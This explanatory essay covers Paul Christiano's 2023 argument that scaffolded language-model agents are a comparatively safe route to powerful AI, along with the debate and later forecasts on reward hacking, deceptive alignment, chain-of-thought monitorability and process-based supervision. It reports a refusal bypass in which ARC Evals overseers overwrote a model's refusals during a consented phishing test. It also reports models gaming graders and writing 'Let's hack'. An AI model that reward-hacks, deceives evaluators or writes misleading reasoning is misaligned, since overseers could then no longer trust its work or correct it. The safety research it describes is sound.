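# Paul Christiano's 2023 argument that language-model agents are a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI

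## What Christiano wrote in July 2023, and why

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. On 31 July 2023 he posted *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected sites that host much of the debate about catastrophic risks from AI. In the months before the post, programmers had begun to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into "agents" that could run code and browse the web with little supervision. Researchers who feared where this might lead disagreed about whether to publish what the agents could do. Christiano favoured publishing, partly because he thought building powerful AI from such agents was safer than reaching the same capability by training ever larger models whose inner workings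 nobody can read.

After a doctorate in learning theory, Christiano joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan 2021). He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained further to produce outputs that the second rates highly. By mid-2023 he headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

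The centre housed a small team, ARC Evals, which Beth Barnes ran and Christiano advised. In 2023 ARC Evals was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for "autonomous replication", meaning whether a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. This is a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do rather than what it tends to do. The team later took the name METR, which appears on the December 2023 version of its main report from that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

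### How an agent of 2023 worked

A language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent (LM agent) is a system that calls a language model repeatedly, with tools and memory, to pursue a goal over many steps. The human-written code and prompts that turn the model into an agent go by the name of scaffolding. The best-known example in 2023 was AutoGPT, an open-source program by Toran Bruce Richards. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, who wrote the ARC Evals report, built their agents on much the same pattern, and illustrated it with the goal "summarize the file info.txt". A run with that goal goes roughly like this:

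1. The scaffolding program sends the model a prompt that contains the goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or handing a subtask to another agent.
2. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, its chain of thought: the file's contents are not in the prompt yet, so the next step is to print them. Then it writes the command that would do so.
3. The program picks the command out of the model's text and executes it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from others.
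4. The program adds the reasoning, the command and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again.
5. The model, with the file's text now in its prompt, writes a summary and ends the run.

A harder goal takes many more turns of the same loop. Each call passes text to the next, and a person can read that text and stop or change it if necessary. In the ARC Evals tests, a human overseer checked actions that would affect the outside world before the program carried them out. Three of the team's four agents could also delegate. The model wrote out a subtask, a new copy started on it with an empty history, and the copies exchanged messages. This is decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks that people can understand and handling each with a separate model call.

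In end-to-end optimization, by contrast, developers train a whole system on its final results and do not prescribe the steps in between. To build a system that summarises files, they would let it attempt the job many thousands of times, score the finished summaries, and adjust the system's internal numbers in whatever direction raised the score. The training would not penalise the system for passing information between its parts in a form no human could follow. The two approaches can also be combined. The model inside an LM agent is itself the product of large-scale training, and developers can train the complete agent on whether it finished its tasks. Christiano's argument therefore depends a good deal on how much of an agent's ability comes from each approach.

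The dangers he had in mind included reward hacking and deceptive alignment. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what was intended, as when a coding system that earns reward for passing tests rewrites the tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, listed avoiding it among five practical research problems. Deceptive alignment, which is harder to catch, means that a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal it intends to pursue later. For example, a bookkeeping system that has somehow acquired the aim of amassing money might keep perfect accounts while its developers are testing it, since a bad result would lead them to retrain it, and then start diverting funds once the tests are over. Christiano thought the existing worries about an AI takeover came mainly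 from scaling up opaque optimization, and that relying on readable steps would ease them.

### The occasion

Christiano wrote the post because ARC Evals asked him to explain publicly why he had been encouraging the team to share more of what it learned about agents. He knew the position was controversial, particularly among effective altruists, many of whom work on risks from AI. The objection was that a good description of an agent's abilities, or of how to test them, also helps people who want to build a better agent.

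This had already happened. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals reported that Auto-GPT's creator had drawn inspiration from a description of the team's evaluations in the GPT-4 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The team did not dismiss the worry, but it thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, and pointed out that LangChain, another toolkit for building on language models, had developed independently before the team's work came out.

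The report came out the day after Christiano's post. Kinniment and colleagues had combined two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude with three scaffolding programs to make four agents, and gave each agent twelve tasks, for 48 runs in all. The easiest task was to find a password on a computer's file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a particular student's university login with a phishing email; the student had consented, and the team intercepted the messages. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They could propose sensible plans and carry out many single steps, but they could not overcome the difficulties they met along the way. In one phishing run of more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the target.

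The authors judged these agents to be far from able to replicate on their own. But they thought the same models could do better, since other people might write better scaffolding, and they expected further training to yield substantially more competent agents. Such training can improve agents without relying on readable scaffolding.

In the phishing run, the model refused to continue ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions. Each time, an overseer replaced the refusal with a line such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", which was usually enough to stop further refusals. Because the interface was readable, the overseers could see where the model refused and easily work around it. Readability therefore offers little protection against an operator who wants the harmful result, even if it helps against an agent that goes astray by itself.

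ARC Evals published the task descriptions, the results and an account of the phishing attempt. It held back complete transcripts, the code, and its more detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals explained that its best guess, like Christiano's but held with less confidence, was that fuller publication would probably have reduced risk. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and without a consensus the team chose caution. ARC Evals was part of Christiano's own organisation, but he argued against its then-current policy in a note added to his post on 1 August, saying that the team should eventually be considerably more liberal about publication. Although the code was unpublished, an outsider wrote a new agent and used it to reproduce results from the report, as described in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on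 language model agents*.

### Two separate reasons for sharing

Christiano wanted to see people publish tasks and test frameworks for LM agents, the results of particular agents, and discussion of what agents do well and badly. He also included information about agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art, to the extent that it is hard to separate from the results. He did not list techniques for training the underlying models.

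Christiano first addresses the common fear that information about agents' capabilities will speed up their development. He replies that a speed-up would be roughly neutral and might even be good, for two reasons. He argues that agents composed of understandable steps are safer than the alternative, and that neglecting them creates an overhang, in which easily reached capabilities go undeveloped until a small investment brings a sudden jump. The rest of the post concerns information about AI capabilities generally. Christiano expects accurate measurement to reduce risk by more than any acceleration would add, because developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions and governments react largely to what AI can demonstrably do. He concludes that people should decide whether to share such information by estimating the benefits and harms, and should not assume secrecy is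 the safe default, since it could itself have catastrophic consequences.

A commenter observed that a reader could doubt everything about agents and still accept the case for measurement. Christiano agreed that either reason was enough to support his conclusion, and said the later parts on measurement were probably more important and perhaps should have come first. "Overall it's not a very well-constructed post," he added. The order seems to have drawn attention away from measurement, because much of the discussion under the post concerns the claim about agents, which his conclusion doesn't need.

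The two reasons are not entirely independent. If LM agents turned out to be an especially dangerous kind of system, publishing information that speeds up their development would do more harm than Christiano allows for, and the benefits of measurement would have to outweigh that greater harm. The argument from measurement could still hold if the argument about agents failed, but less strongly.

### What he did not claim

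Christiano's claim about language-model agents is comparative. "At a fixed level of capability", he wrote, relying more on LM agents and less on larger models makes people safer. If two systems can do the same work, one a very large model and the other a smaller model with more elaborate scaffolding, he prefers the second. This does not imply that the second is safe enough to build, or that a strong agent is safer than a weak one. Later, in the comments, he wrote that the safest course would be to build no powerful AI for a very long time, which he thought would take strong global coordination. He was writing mostly about AI takeover, and allowed in a footnote that agents might bring new risks as large as the familiar ones. If so, he would be even keener to explore them early.

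Christiano writes about "powerful AI" in the post and never uses the abbreviation "AGI". Where he needs a threshold, he picks a practical one, such as AI good enough to help with alignment research. The phrase "a particularly safe route to agi" comes from a commenter describing an essay written with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini.

Christiano's case for the safety of language-model agents depends on breaking work into tasks that people understand, with legible interfaces between them. Working in English is not enough to ensure this. He expressly excluded systems in which single model calls are just "cogs in the Turing machine", an abstract computer that can carry out any computation by repeating tiny operations on symbols. In principle, a million model calls could be chained together in this way, each reading and writing ordinary words, without any reader being able to make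 out the overall purpose. The argument would not cover such a system, even though it is built from language models.

Although Christiano called language-model agents "unusually safe", he said he was ambivalent about the net effect of speeding up their development. He tentatively guessed that it was positive, but he expected better agents to attract more investment to machine learning as a whole, leaving less time to prepare. He strongly discouraged anyone from accelerating agents as a safety strategy, because industry researchers would find the improvements anyway and an extra person's effort would achieve little. He described the post as an outline of his view and said he did not think it made a complete or convincing argument.

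Christiano had held this view for years. In a footnote, he points to his post from early 2015, which he thinks already describes LM agents in essentially the form that seemed most plausible in 2023, and to a 2016 proposal called ALBA. ALBA includes a bootstrapping procedure in which models trained with human feedback solve harder problems using chain of thought and decomposition. He explained the general idea again in the comments. Developers would use those techniques to get better performance out of a model, then train the model to produce the improved results directly, a step known as distillation. Repeating this process might lead from weak systems that people can trust to strong ones that they can still trust. Agents are partly a way to supply good training signals to later models, so Christiano's picture always included further training. He admitted that he included the footnote mostly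 because he was proud of how the picture had held up. The footnote shows that he did not invent the argument to suit the products of 2023, but an early forecast that agents would matter is not evidence that they are safe.

In an early comment on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Christiano's definition of an LM agent was too narrow. Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would produce systems that would be called LM agents but lack the readable structure. Christiano revised the relevant section in response, stressing that he meant understanding of LM agents, the sort of knowledge that helps people engineer better scaffolding, rather than progress in optimizing agents end to end.

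## Why agents built from readable steps might be safer

Christiano revised his claim to cover only agents whose ability comes from scaffolding. He gave four reasons for thinking these agents are safer than other systems of the same ability. The reasons rest on separate premises, so an objection can defeat one without defeating the others.

### Steps that people would approve

An agent like AutoGPT takes a goal in English and chooses actions that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Its underlying model learned from human writing and human ratings, so its predictions of what people would do shape every step. Christiano inferred that nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score, which leaves the agent much less to exploit. He thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable.

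The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached a similar view of agents in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), and they give an example of how training a system to maximize a score can go wrong. Researchers wanted a system to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. The user of a language-model agent would ask it to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and GPT-4 can recognize that flipping the brick doesn't do that.

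However, people sometimes give high ratings to behavior that doesn't deserve them. The same essay mentions a system, trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, that learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to succeed. Habryka similarly objected that models trained on ratings pursue a messy mixture of aims, including flattering the user. Christiano replied that when such models do something clever, they are almost always solving a task people understand, roughly as a human demonstrator would do it or a human evaluator would like it. He wrote that nothing else in their training optimized them to take intelligent actions in the world. His claim was about the training methods of 2023. Once developers also reward an agent for finishing tasks, it can again learn to score well without doing what they intended.

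Oversight can also reintroduce a score for the agent to optimize. One commenter, who agreed with the general argument, imagined a second model that grades each action the agent proposes. If developers set the agent up to get as many proposals accepted as possible, it may learn whatever phrasing gets them approved. Even without training, an agent that rewords a rejected proposal until it passes is doing a mild version of this. Approval of each step is therefore a better safeguard when the agent isn't being pushed to get its proposals approved.

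### The same ability from a weaker model

If scaffolding improves, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano held that the risk of deceptive alignment depends directly on the complexity of the model that developers optimize end to end, so a weaker model should pose less risk. He presumably thought that a model needs a lot of hidden computation to keep an aim of its own, recognise that it is in training and work out what its trainers want to see. He didn't defend the link between complexity and deception, or estimate how capable a model must be before it can deceive. If useful agents need models above that threshold, choosing the weaker of two such models may not reduce the risk much.

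A commenter could not see which less safe path Christiano wanted these agents to replace, since nothing else looked nearly as easy. Some researchers had suggested old-fashioned reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, but thought that path substantially harder. The commenter then guessed that Christiano was comparing two sources of ability, larger models and better scaffolding. Christiano's answer fits that guess. He wrote that, at a fixed level of capability, a small shift towards better agents and smaller models makes deception less likely, makes oversight easier, and reduces the benefit of optimizing on outcomes. *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe*, a forum post that invited readers to compare designs in this way, later used his answer as its opening example.

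The comparison matters only if scaffolding can substitute for model size, which Habryka doubted. He distinguished real decomposition from prompts that help a model think, and he knew of no case outside contrived tasks where decomposition beat good prompting. Christiano granted that complex agents had so far added only a little, but he thought chain of thought, simple decomposition and tool use already mattered and would matter more.

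Another commenter offered a counterexample from the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected GPT-4 to the game through a program that ran in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes code to do it, and the program runs the code in the game.
3. GPT-4 revises the code in the light of errors and messages from the game, for up to four rounds.
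4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the code goes into a library of skills for later use.

The team did not train GPT-4 further. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as its rivals. It took 6 rounds on average to reach wooden tools, while a version of AutoGPT that the team adapted to the game took 92. The team then removed or replaced parts of the scaffolding. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, and dropping the second copy's verdicts cut it by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. AutoGPT failed all four tasks in a new world by itself, but completed three of them at least once when given the library.

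Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example, but wondered whether people built such elaborate scaffolding only because they couldn't train the model. He guessed that OpenAI would use reinforcement learning and need far less scaffolding. The commenter had already answered part of this, saying that training is expensive and that for many tasks somebody would get a scaffold to work passably first. But the commenter thought scaffolding might lose its lead in some of the most consequential work, such as finding insights in a large body of information the model hasn't memorised, a task that is hard to split into smaller ones.

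With the same scaffolding, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. The reported ratios imply roughly 11 items for GPT-3.5 with Voyager's full scaffolding and 19 for the best rival agent, so the stronger model probably mattered more here than the better scaffolding. *Voyager* is good evidence that scaffolding can multiply what a given model does, but little evidence that it can make up for a weaker model, at least across a gap as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

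### Seeing what the system is doing

Breaking the work into readable steps makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why, and gives people more chances to step in. Christiano considered this a natural way to improve safety, whatever the threat.

Suppose two systems pay a company's suppliers' invoices equally well. In the first, a program gives a small model one invoice at a time and calls it four times per invoice, to read out the amount and bank account, find the matching order, compare the account with the one on file, and draft the payment. In the second, a large model receives all the invoices, the order book and access to the bank, and returns a list of payments.

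| What the overseer wants to check | Small model, much scaffolding | Large model, little scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The opening prompt and the instruction for each call | The opening prompt |
| The division of the work | The program's code | Whatever plan the model writes down |
| Intermediate results | The text that passes between calls | Whatever notes the model makes |
| Where to step in | Between any two calls | Before the run, or before the money leaves |
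| What stays hidden | The computation inside each short call | The computation behind the whole job |

Suppose one invoice is a forgery with a criminal's account number on it. If the small model's system pays it, the overseer can look up the third call, find that it reported a match where there was none, and replace that call with a line of ordinary code. If the large model pays it, the overseer can ask for an explanation, but that explanation is only more text from the same model. To steal deliberately, the small model's calls would have to coordinate through text that a person can read, or each act on the same hidden aim without communicating. The large model could plan the whole theft without writing any of it down.

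This advantage shrinks if the written steps are misleading. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because of a bias in the prompt without mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and thought that agents would not receive biased prompts. The second reason seems too optimistic, since an agent that reads email and web pages takes in text from people who may well want to bias it.

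Habryka's objection to the definition is most serious for this argument, because agents trained end to end would be hard to audit. He called end-to-end training "among the worst ways AI could develop" for alignment, and suggested that Christiano endorse only agents that use explicit decomposition and avoid such training. He also thought that training on human ratings, which favours short answers, already pushed models to plan internally. His main doubt was whether developers would keep building agents with readable steps, and it led to an exchange of forecasts.

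In 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about the strategic implications of language models, tied the difference in safety to the source of an agent's agency. A model might imitate an agent it has read about, which he considered mostly a side issue. Scaffolding can supply agency openly, by giving the model an explicit goal, asking it for plans and feeding those plans back in. Agency can also come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, when developers select for whatever performs well. People can read a scaffolded system's written thoughts and rewrite its goals, but they may not understand the goals a model acquires through fine-tuning at all. He also worried about combining the two, because a fine-tuned model with its own goals might have reason to misrepresent its thoughts in the scaffold's readable text.

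Christiano therefore thought it fine to train models to give honest and helpful answers on small matters, but not to train them to be effective at large tasks in the world. He also warned against automatically testing thousands of scaffolds on a single task, since that could select for hidden agency as training does.

This policy faces an economic difficulty, which Cotton-Barratt took seriously. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems with human knowledge built in. Hand-designed, readable scaffolding seems likely to be overtaken too. Cotton-Barratt answered that readable systems can also use more computing power. For example, language models could propose many scaffolds that people understand, and developers could search among them. He also suggested that researchers might insist on transparency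 even if the systems performed somewhat worse. That second answer depends on what developers choose to do, so it doesn't remove Habryka's doubt.

### Training stronger systems that people can still trust

Christiano also thought agents offered the most plausible route to trusted systems more capable than people. Developers would use distillation, training a model on the better answers that scaffolding produces. If overseers can follow the steps behind those answers, they have some grounds for trusting the model that learned from them. But distillation moves work out of readable text and into the model, where nobody can follow it. Whether the model can be trusted then depends on the kind of training developers use for distillation.

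A critic in the comments shared Christiano's hopes for chain of thought and decomposition, and for that reason wanted to keep reinforcement learning out. Reinforcement learning over long horizons rewards an agent for results that arrive many steps later. The critic argued that this encourages a capable enough agent to interfere with its own feedback. For instance, an agent rewarded when the accounts balance might do best by altering the accounts. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy what people do, seemed safer to the critic. Another participant in the debate argued that this is because an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a system trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it.

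Christiano replied that human-level AI relying on chain of thought alone would probably not be competitive, so developers would need distillation. They could distill through imitation, but this significantly impairs performance and introduces artifacts. He preferred process-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's judgement of it and not on its consequences. The overseer might first read a justification, hear a debate about the action or consult other AI systems. In the accounts example, the overseer would reward the agent for proposing an entry that the overseer found sound, whatever the balance turned out to be. Christiano thought this about as safe as imitation, and guessed that it cut the chance of a hopelessly uncompetitive system by perhaps 30%. If it also fell short, developers would need new techniques or some careful use of outcomes.

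The critic thought governments could ban advanced reinforcement learning. He or she noted that rich countries give up a great deal of growth by restricting immigration, that few states have nuclear weapons, and that large numbers of AI imitators could help enforce a ban. Another commenter answered that AI might multiply a country's economy by ten or more within a decade, so a single defector could undo the agreement. Christiano was generally optimistic about coordination, but said this would require somewhat better coordination than the world had managed with nuclear weapons.

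Christiano also doubted that banning reinforcement learning ("no RL") was the right rule. A system can game a reward without reinforcement learning if it plans against a model of the reward, predicts which actions will score well, or makes many attempts and trains on the best. Preventing all of that would require monitoring every use of AI, not just training runs. He was also not convinced that the ban would help much against deceptive alignment. A limit on model size is easier to enforce, and he thought it was closer to the real goal, which was to "minimize the amount of black-box end-to-end optimization you do". He therefore preferred smaller models trained with process-based reinforcement learning to larger models trained to imitate. He would quickly change his mind if evidence showed that process-based reinforcement learning raised the risk of deceptive alignment at a fixed level of capability.

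The critic partly accepted this, but said the approach's safety depended on how short-sighted the training was. If an overseer discusses a proposal with a large group of people and AI assistants before scoring it, the proposal has already affected the world by influencing that discussion. The critic also weakly disagreed with Christiano's ranking, and thought that changing the objective was more likely to cause trouble than making the imitator bigger, but did not expect much trouble from either. The two never settled which was riskier, and neither suggested an experiment.

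The idea has caused confusion elsewhere. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a somewhat sceptical post, it came mainly from Christiano by way of the writer Holden Karnofsky, and it took a comment thread of 7,000 words to establish what Karnofsky meant. The newer name in that title comes from *MONA* (2025), which gives a close relative of the proposal a mathematical form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving aside any discount for later rewards, an agent at its first step learns to maximise

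r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step. It can therefore gain by setting up a trick at step one that pays off at step three. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. The agent still acts with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. It gains nothing from an opaque scheme whose value the overseer can't see. Unlike Christiano's version, this one keeps the immediate reward r₁, which may depend on what the action does.

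*MONA* describes the change as a trade-off that reduces reward hacking over many steps but increases single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. This supports Christiano's view that the source of a reward matters more than whether developers use reinforcement learning at all. An agent could still learn to persuade its overseer, however, and the paper does not directly address deceptive alignment, the risk that Christiano had said would change his mind.

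### Goals and beliefs stored as text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus less on small models than on what an agent stores in its files. In the agents they describe, the program stores goals, beliefs, plans and observations as English sentences, and the model uses them to decide what to do next. An overseer can read the files to learn the agent's goals. They also expect such agents to distinguish means from ends. Researchers once trained a system to open chests with keys, then moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, where it kept collecting keys for their own sake. An agent with the written goal of opening chests, and a note that keys are useful for this, would collect only as many as it needed.

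The two philosophers tried to quantify the benefit, starting from estimates by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. If people build AI as generally capable as humans, Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.4 that aligned systems will be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. He gave 0.65 that some misaligned systems will then seek power in damaging ways, 0.4 that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and 0.95 that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. The two philosophers thought language-model agents cut the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If "very substantially" means a tenfold cut and "moderately" means a halving, the total falls to about 0.05%. If they mean a halving and a cut of a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%. These totals differ almost fortyfold, and neither reading is based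 on measurement.

They went further than Christiano in their advice. He discouraged people from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, while they wanted any money spent on AI capabilities to go to language-model agents first. But they agreed with him about the underlying model, writing that the safest route might be to keep something like GPT-4 and improve its memory and tools.

The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that the goals written in the files may not be the ones that drive the system. A much more advanced model might develop aims of its own and, when asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, write a plan that secretly served them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers steer an agent, so it has no motive to mislead and wouldn't know how to. They add that because its weights don't change while the agent runs, it could follow a long-term scheme only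 by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people would find them.

Both replies depend on agents being built as they were in early 2023, from models trained for other purposes. If a developer trains the model to act as an agent, the model learns what the first reply depends on it not knowing. A model that acquired an aim in training would also carry it into every call, without needing a note to remember it. As a last safeguard, they suggest having a weaker model such as GPT-4 check every plan, which brings back the danger that the agent learns to satisfy its checker. When a reader objected that they had overstated how firmly an agent's design ties its behaviour to its written goals, one of them agreed that the safety claims would need empirical testing.

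## How the forecasts about agents turned out

Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about what developers would build, and each wrote what he expected in the comments. Habryka suggested a bet. Christiano was happy to make one if they could settle what to measure, but most of the forecasts have no date or unit, so judging them takes some interpretation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #23*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, somewhat agreed that language-model agents were safer, but he thought Habryka's objections were good. He expected the agents' strategies to become "less human-like and harder to follow" as the systems learned to do more of their thinking internally.

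| Forecaster | Forecast in 2023 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | End-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy" | Failed |
| Habryka | Developers would do more of it, and it would make "a big difference in task performance" | Borne out |
| Habryka | A company able to train its own models would need much less scaffolding | Mostly borne out |
| Christiano | A 50% chance that decomposition which hides context from subtasks would obviously help about as much as chain of thought | Undecided, leaning against |
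| Christiano | The gaps between instant answers, chain of thought and tool use would widen | Borne out |
| Christiano | Models trained end to end would still use "superficially human-comprehensible reasoning steps" | Borne out so far |
| Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz | Internal reasoning would take over from written reasoning | Failed so far on hard tasks |
| Habryka | Chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved | Undecided |
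| Christiano | Agents might reach human-level usefulness before "any serious form of reward hacking" | Failed |

### Training on results

Towards the end of 2024, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. Their training works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests.
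2. The model attempts each problem, usually several times, and writes out its reasoning.
3. The program checks the final answers and ignores the reasoning.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that the kind of writing that led to correct answers becomes more likely.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He writes that reasoning models and spending more computation on each answer brought a "massive step" in performance. Developers still use a great deal of RLHF on these models.

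This is the kind of end-to-end optimization Habryka had in mind. Christiano wrongly guessed that its effect would probably be smaller than that of RLHF. In the same exchange, he said models were good at chain of thought almost entirely because they copied human reasoning, and hardly at all because reinforcement learning had taught them new ways to think. That may have been true in 2023, but it isn't true of models whose reasoning has been trained this way.

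One commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* predicted massive pressure to improve agents once they could compete economically in many fields. The commenter wrote that developers could then put an optimizer on top of the agent and use it to train the model, "burning away the interpretability/safety benefits". Developers did turn to optimization, but more of the interpretability has survived so far than the commenter feared.

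Elaborate scaffolding has lost some of its importance. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares simple scaffolds with commercial ones on software tasks. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It also ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's product, which has much longer prompts, includes instructions to keep a to-do list, and lets the model start subagents to search code or plan. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's product, and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that uses separate model calls before every step to advise, propose actions and rate the proposals.

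METR recalculated the scores on many random resamplings of the results to test whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its score. The comparison may slightly understate how well both products perform, because they are mostly used with a person checking in now and then, and METR tested them without anyone checking in. Still, any gains were far smaller than those scaffolding brought in *Voyager*, and Habryka's guess about scaffolding seems to have been mostly right for software tasks.

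The same comparison between Claude Code and ReAct is some evidence about Christiano's 50% forecast. A subagent normally starts with a short prompt of its own, while ReAct keeps everything in one history. If hiding context helped as much as chain of thought does, Claude Code should have done much better than ReAct. But the two scaffolds differ in other ways, and the model did not have to use subagents. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which splits up every decision, than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. Christiano had said that he held no strong view about complex decomposition unless context length was a serious limitation, so a fairer test would use tasks too large for one prompt. Because his forecast was 50%, he would not have been badly wrong whatever the result.

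### What models still have to write down

Christiano did better on what the trained models would look like. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models might keep needing written reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers and can't come back down. If the upper layers work out something that the lower layers need, the model has to write it as a token and read it in again at the next step. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text.

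This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned to write from human language and tend to keep using words as people do.

The best evidence on recent models comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long serial reasoning without a chain of thought. METR based this conclusion on information about the models' architecture and on tests of their performance without reasoning on four benchmarks.

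Over the same years, agents that could reason in writing and use tools improved quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks they can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Christiano's forecast of widening gaps therefore looks right, but this trend also includes improvements in the underlying models. A direct test would compare the same models with and without written reasoning over several years.

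He was also right that models trained end to end would keep using readable steps and human tools. Codex and Claude Code edit files, run commands and work through lists. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This makes the reasoning more useful to an overseer, who would learn less from it if it had been trained to look that way.

Habryka and Mowshowitz expected internal reasoning to take over, but by early 2026 it had not done so on hard tasks at these four companies. It may still happen. Korbak and colleagues describe experimental models that reason in strings of numbers and might not need to put any thoughts into words. If a leading developer adopted such a design, Christiano's forecast, which has held so far, could suddenly fail.

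### Whether the writing can be trusted

A readable chain of thought may still leave out information that the model used. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which models solved problems with clues available, and an automated monitor read their reasoning to judge whether they had used the clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for the monitor to tell. For example, if a clue gives the answer outright, the model can use it without mentioning it, but if the clue is in a cipher, the model will probably have to decode it in writing, where the monitor can see it.

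Christiano had predicted much the same pattern. He expected chain of thought to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because better models could answer them without writing out their reasoning, but he thought the hardest questions would still require it. Habryka forecast a general decline in faithfulness. METR's result favours Christiano's forecast, but it comes from a single period, and confirming which forecast is right would take comparable measurements on successive generations of models.

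End-to-end training on results, which Habryka feared, may in one respect have made agents' writing more candid and informative than it was in 2023, an effect that neither man predicted. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a person prompts an ordinary chatbot to think aloud, its reasoning comes under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model's chain of thought is mostly free of this pressure, because the reward depends on the answer. It can therefore contain intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, and models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw.

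Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. Much more training on results could make the reasoning drift away from plain English, since the reward doesn't depend on whether people can read it. Developers could also make the reasoning less reliable by rewarding it for looking good, which teaches a model to write such reasoning whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Even rewarding good-looking answers might affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same parts of the model produce both. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model.

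The second danger is a problem for process-based reinforcement learning, the method Christiano prefers. If the overseer reads the model's own chain of thought as the justification for an action, rewarding the model for the overseer's approval gives it an incentive to write persuasively. Developers could reduce the problem by showing the overseer only the proposed action and a separate explanation, but the overseer would then lose some of the information that made readable steps attractive. Korbak and colleagues do not resolve this trade-off, and accept that some supervision of reasoning might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

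People who read a lot of raw reasoning have found other problems. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the evaluation company Apollo Research discusses transcripts in which models think about how a grader will score them and reason their way to conclusions that suit them. A monitor that reads such text can still be fooled if the argument is plausible enough.

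### Reward hacking came early

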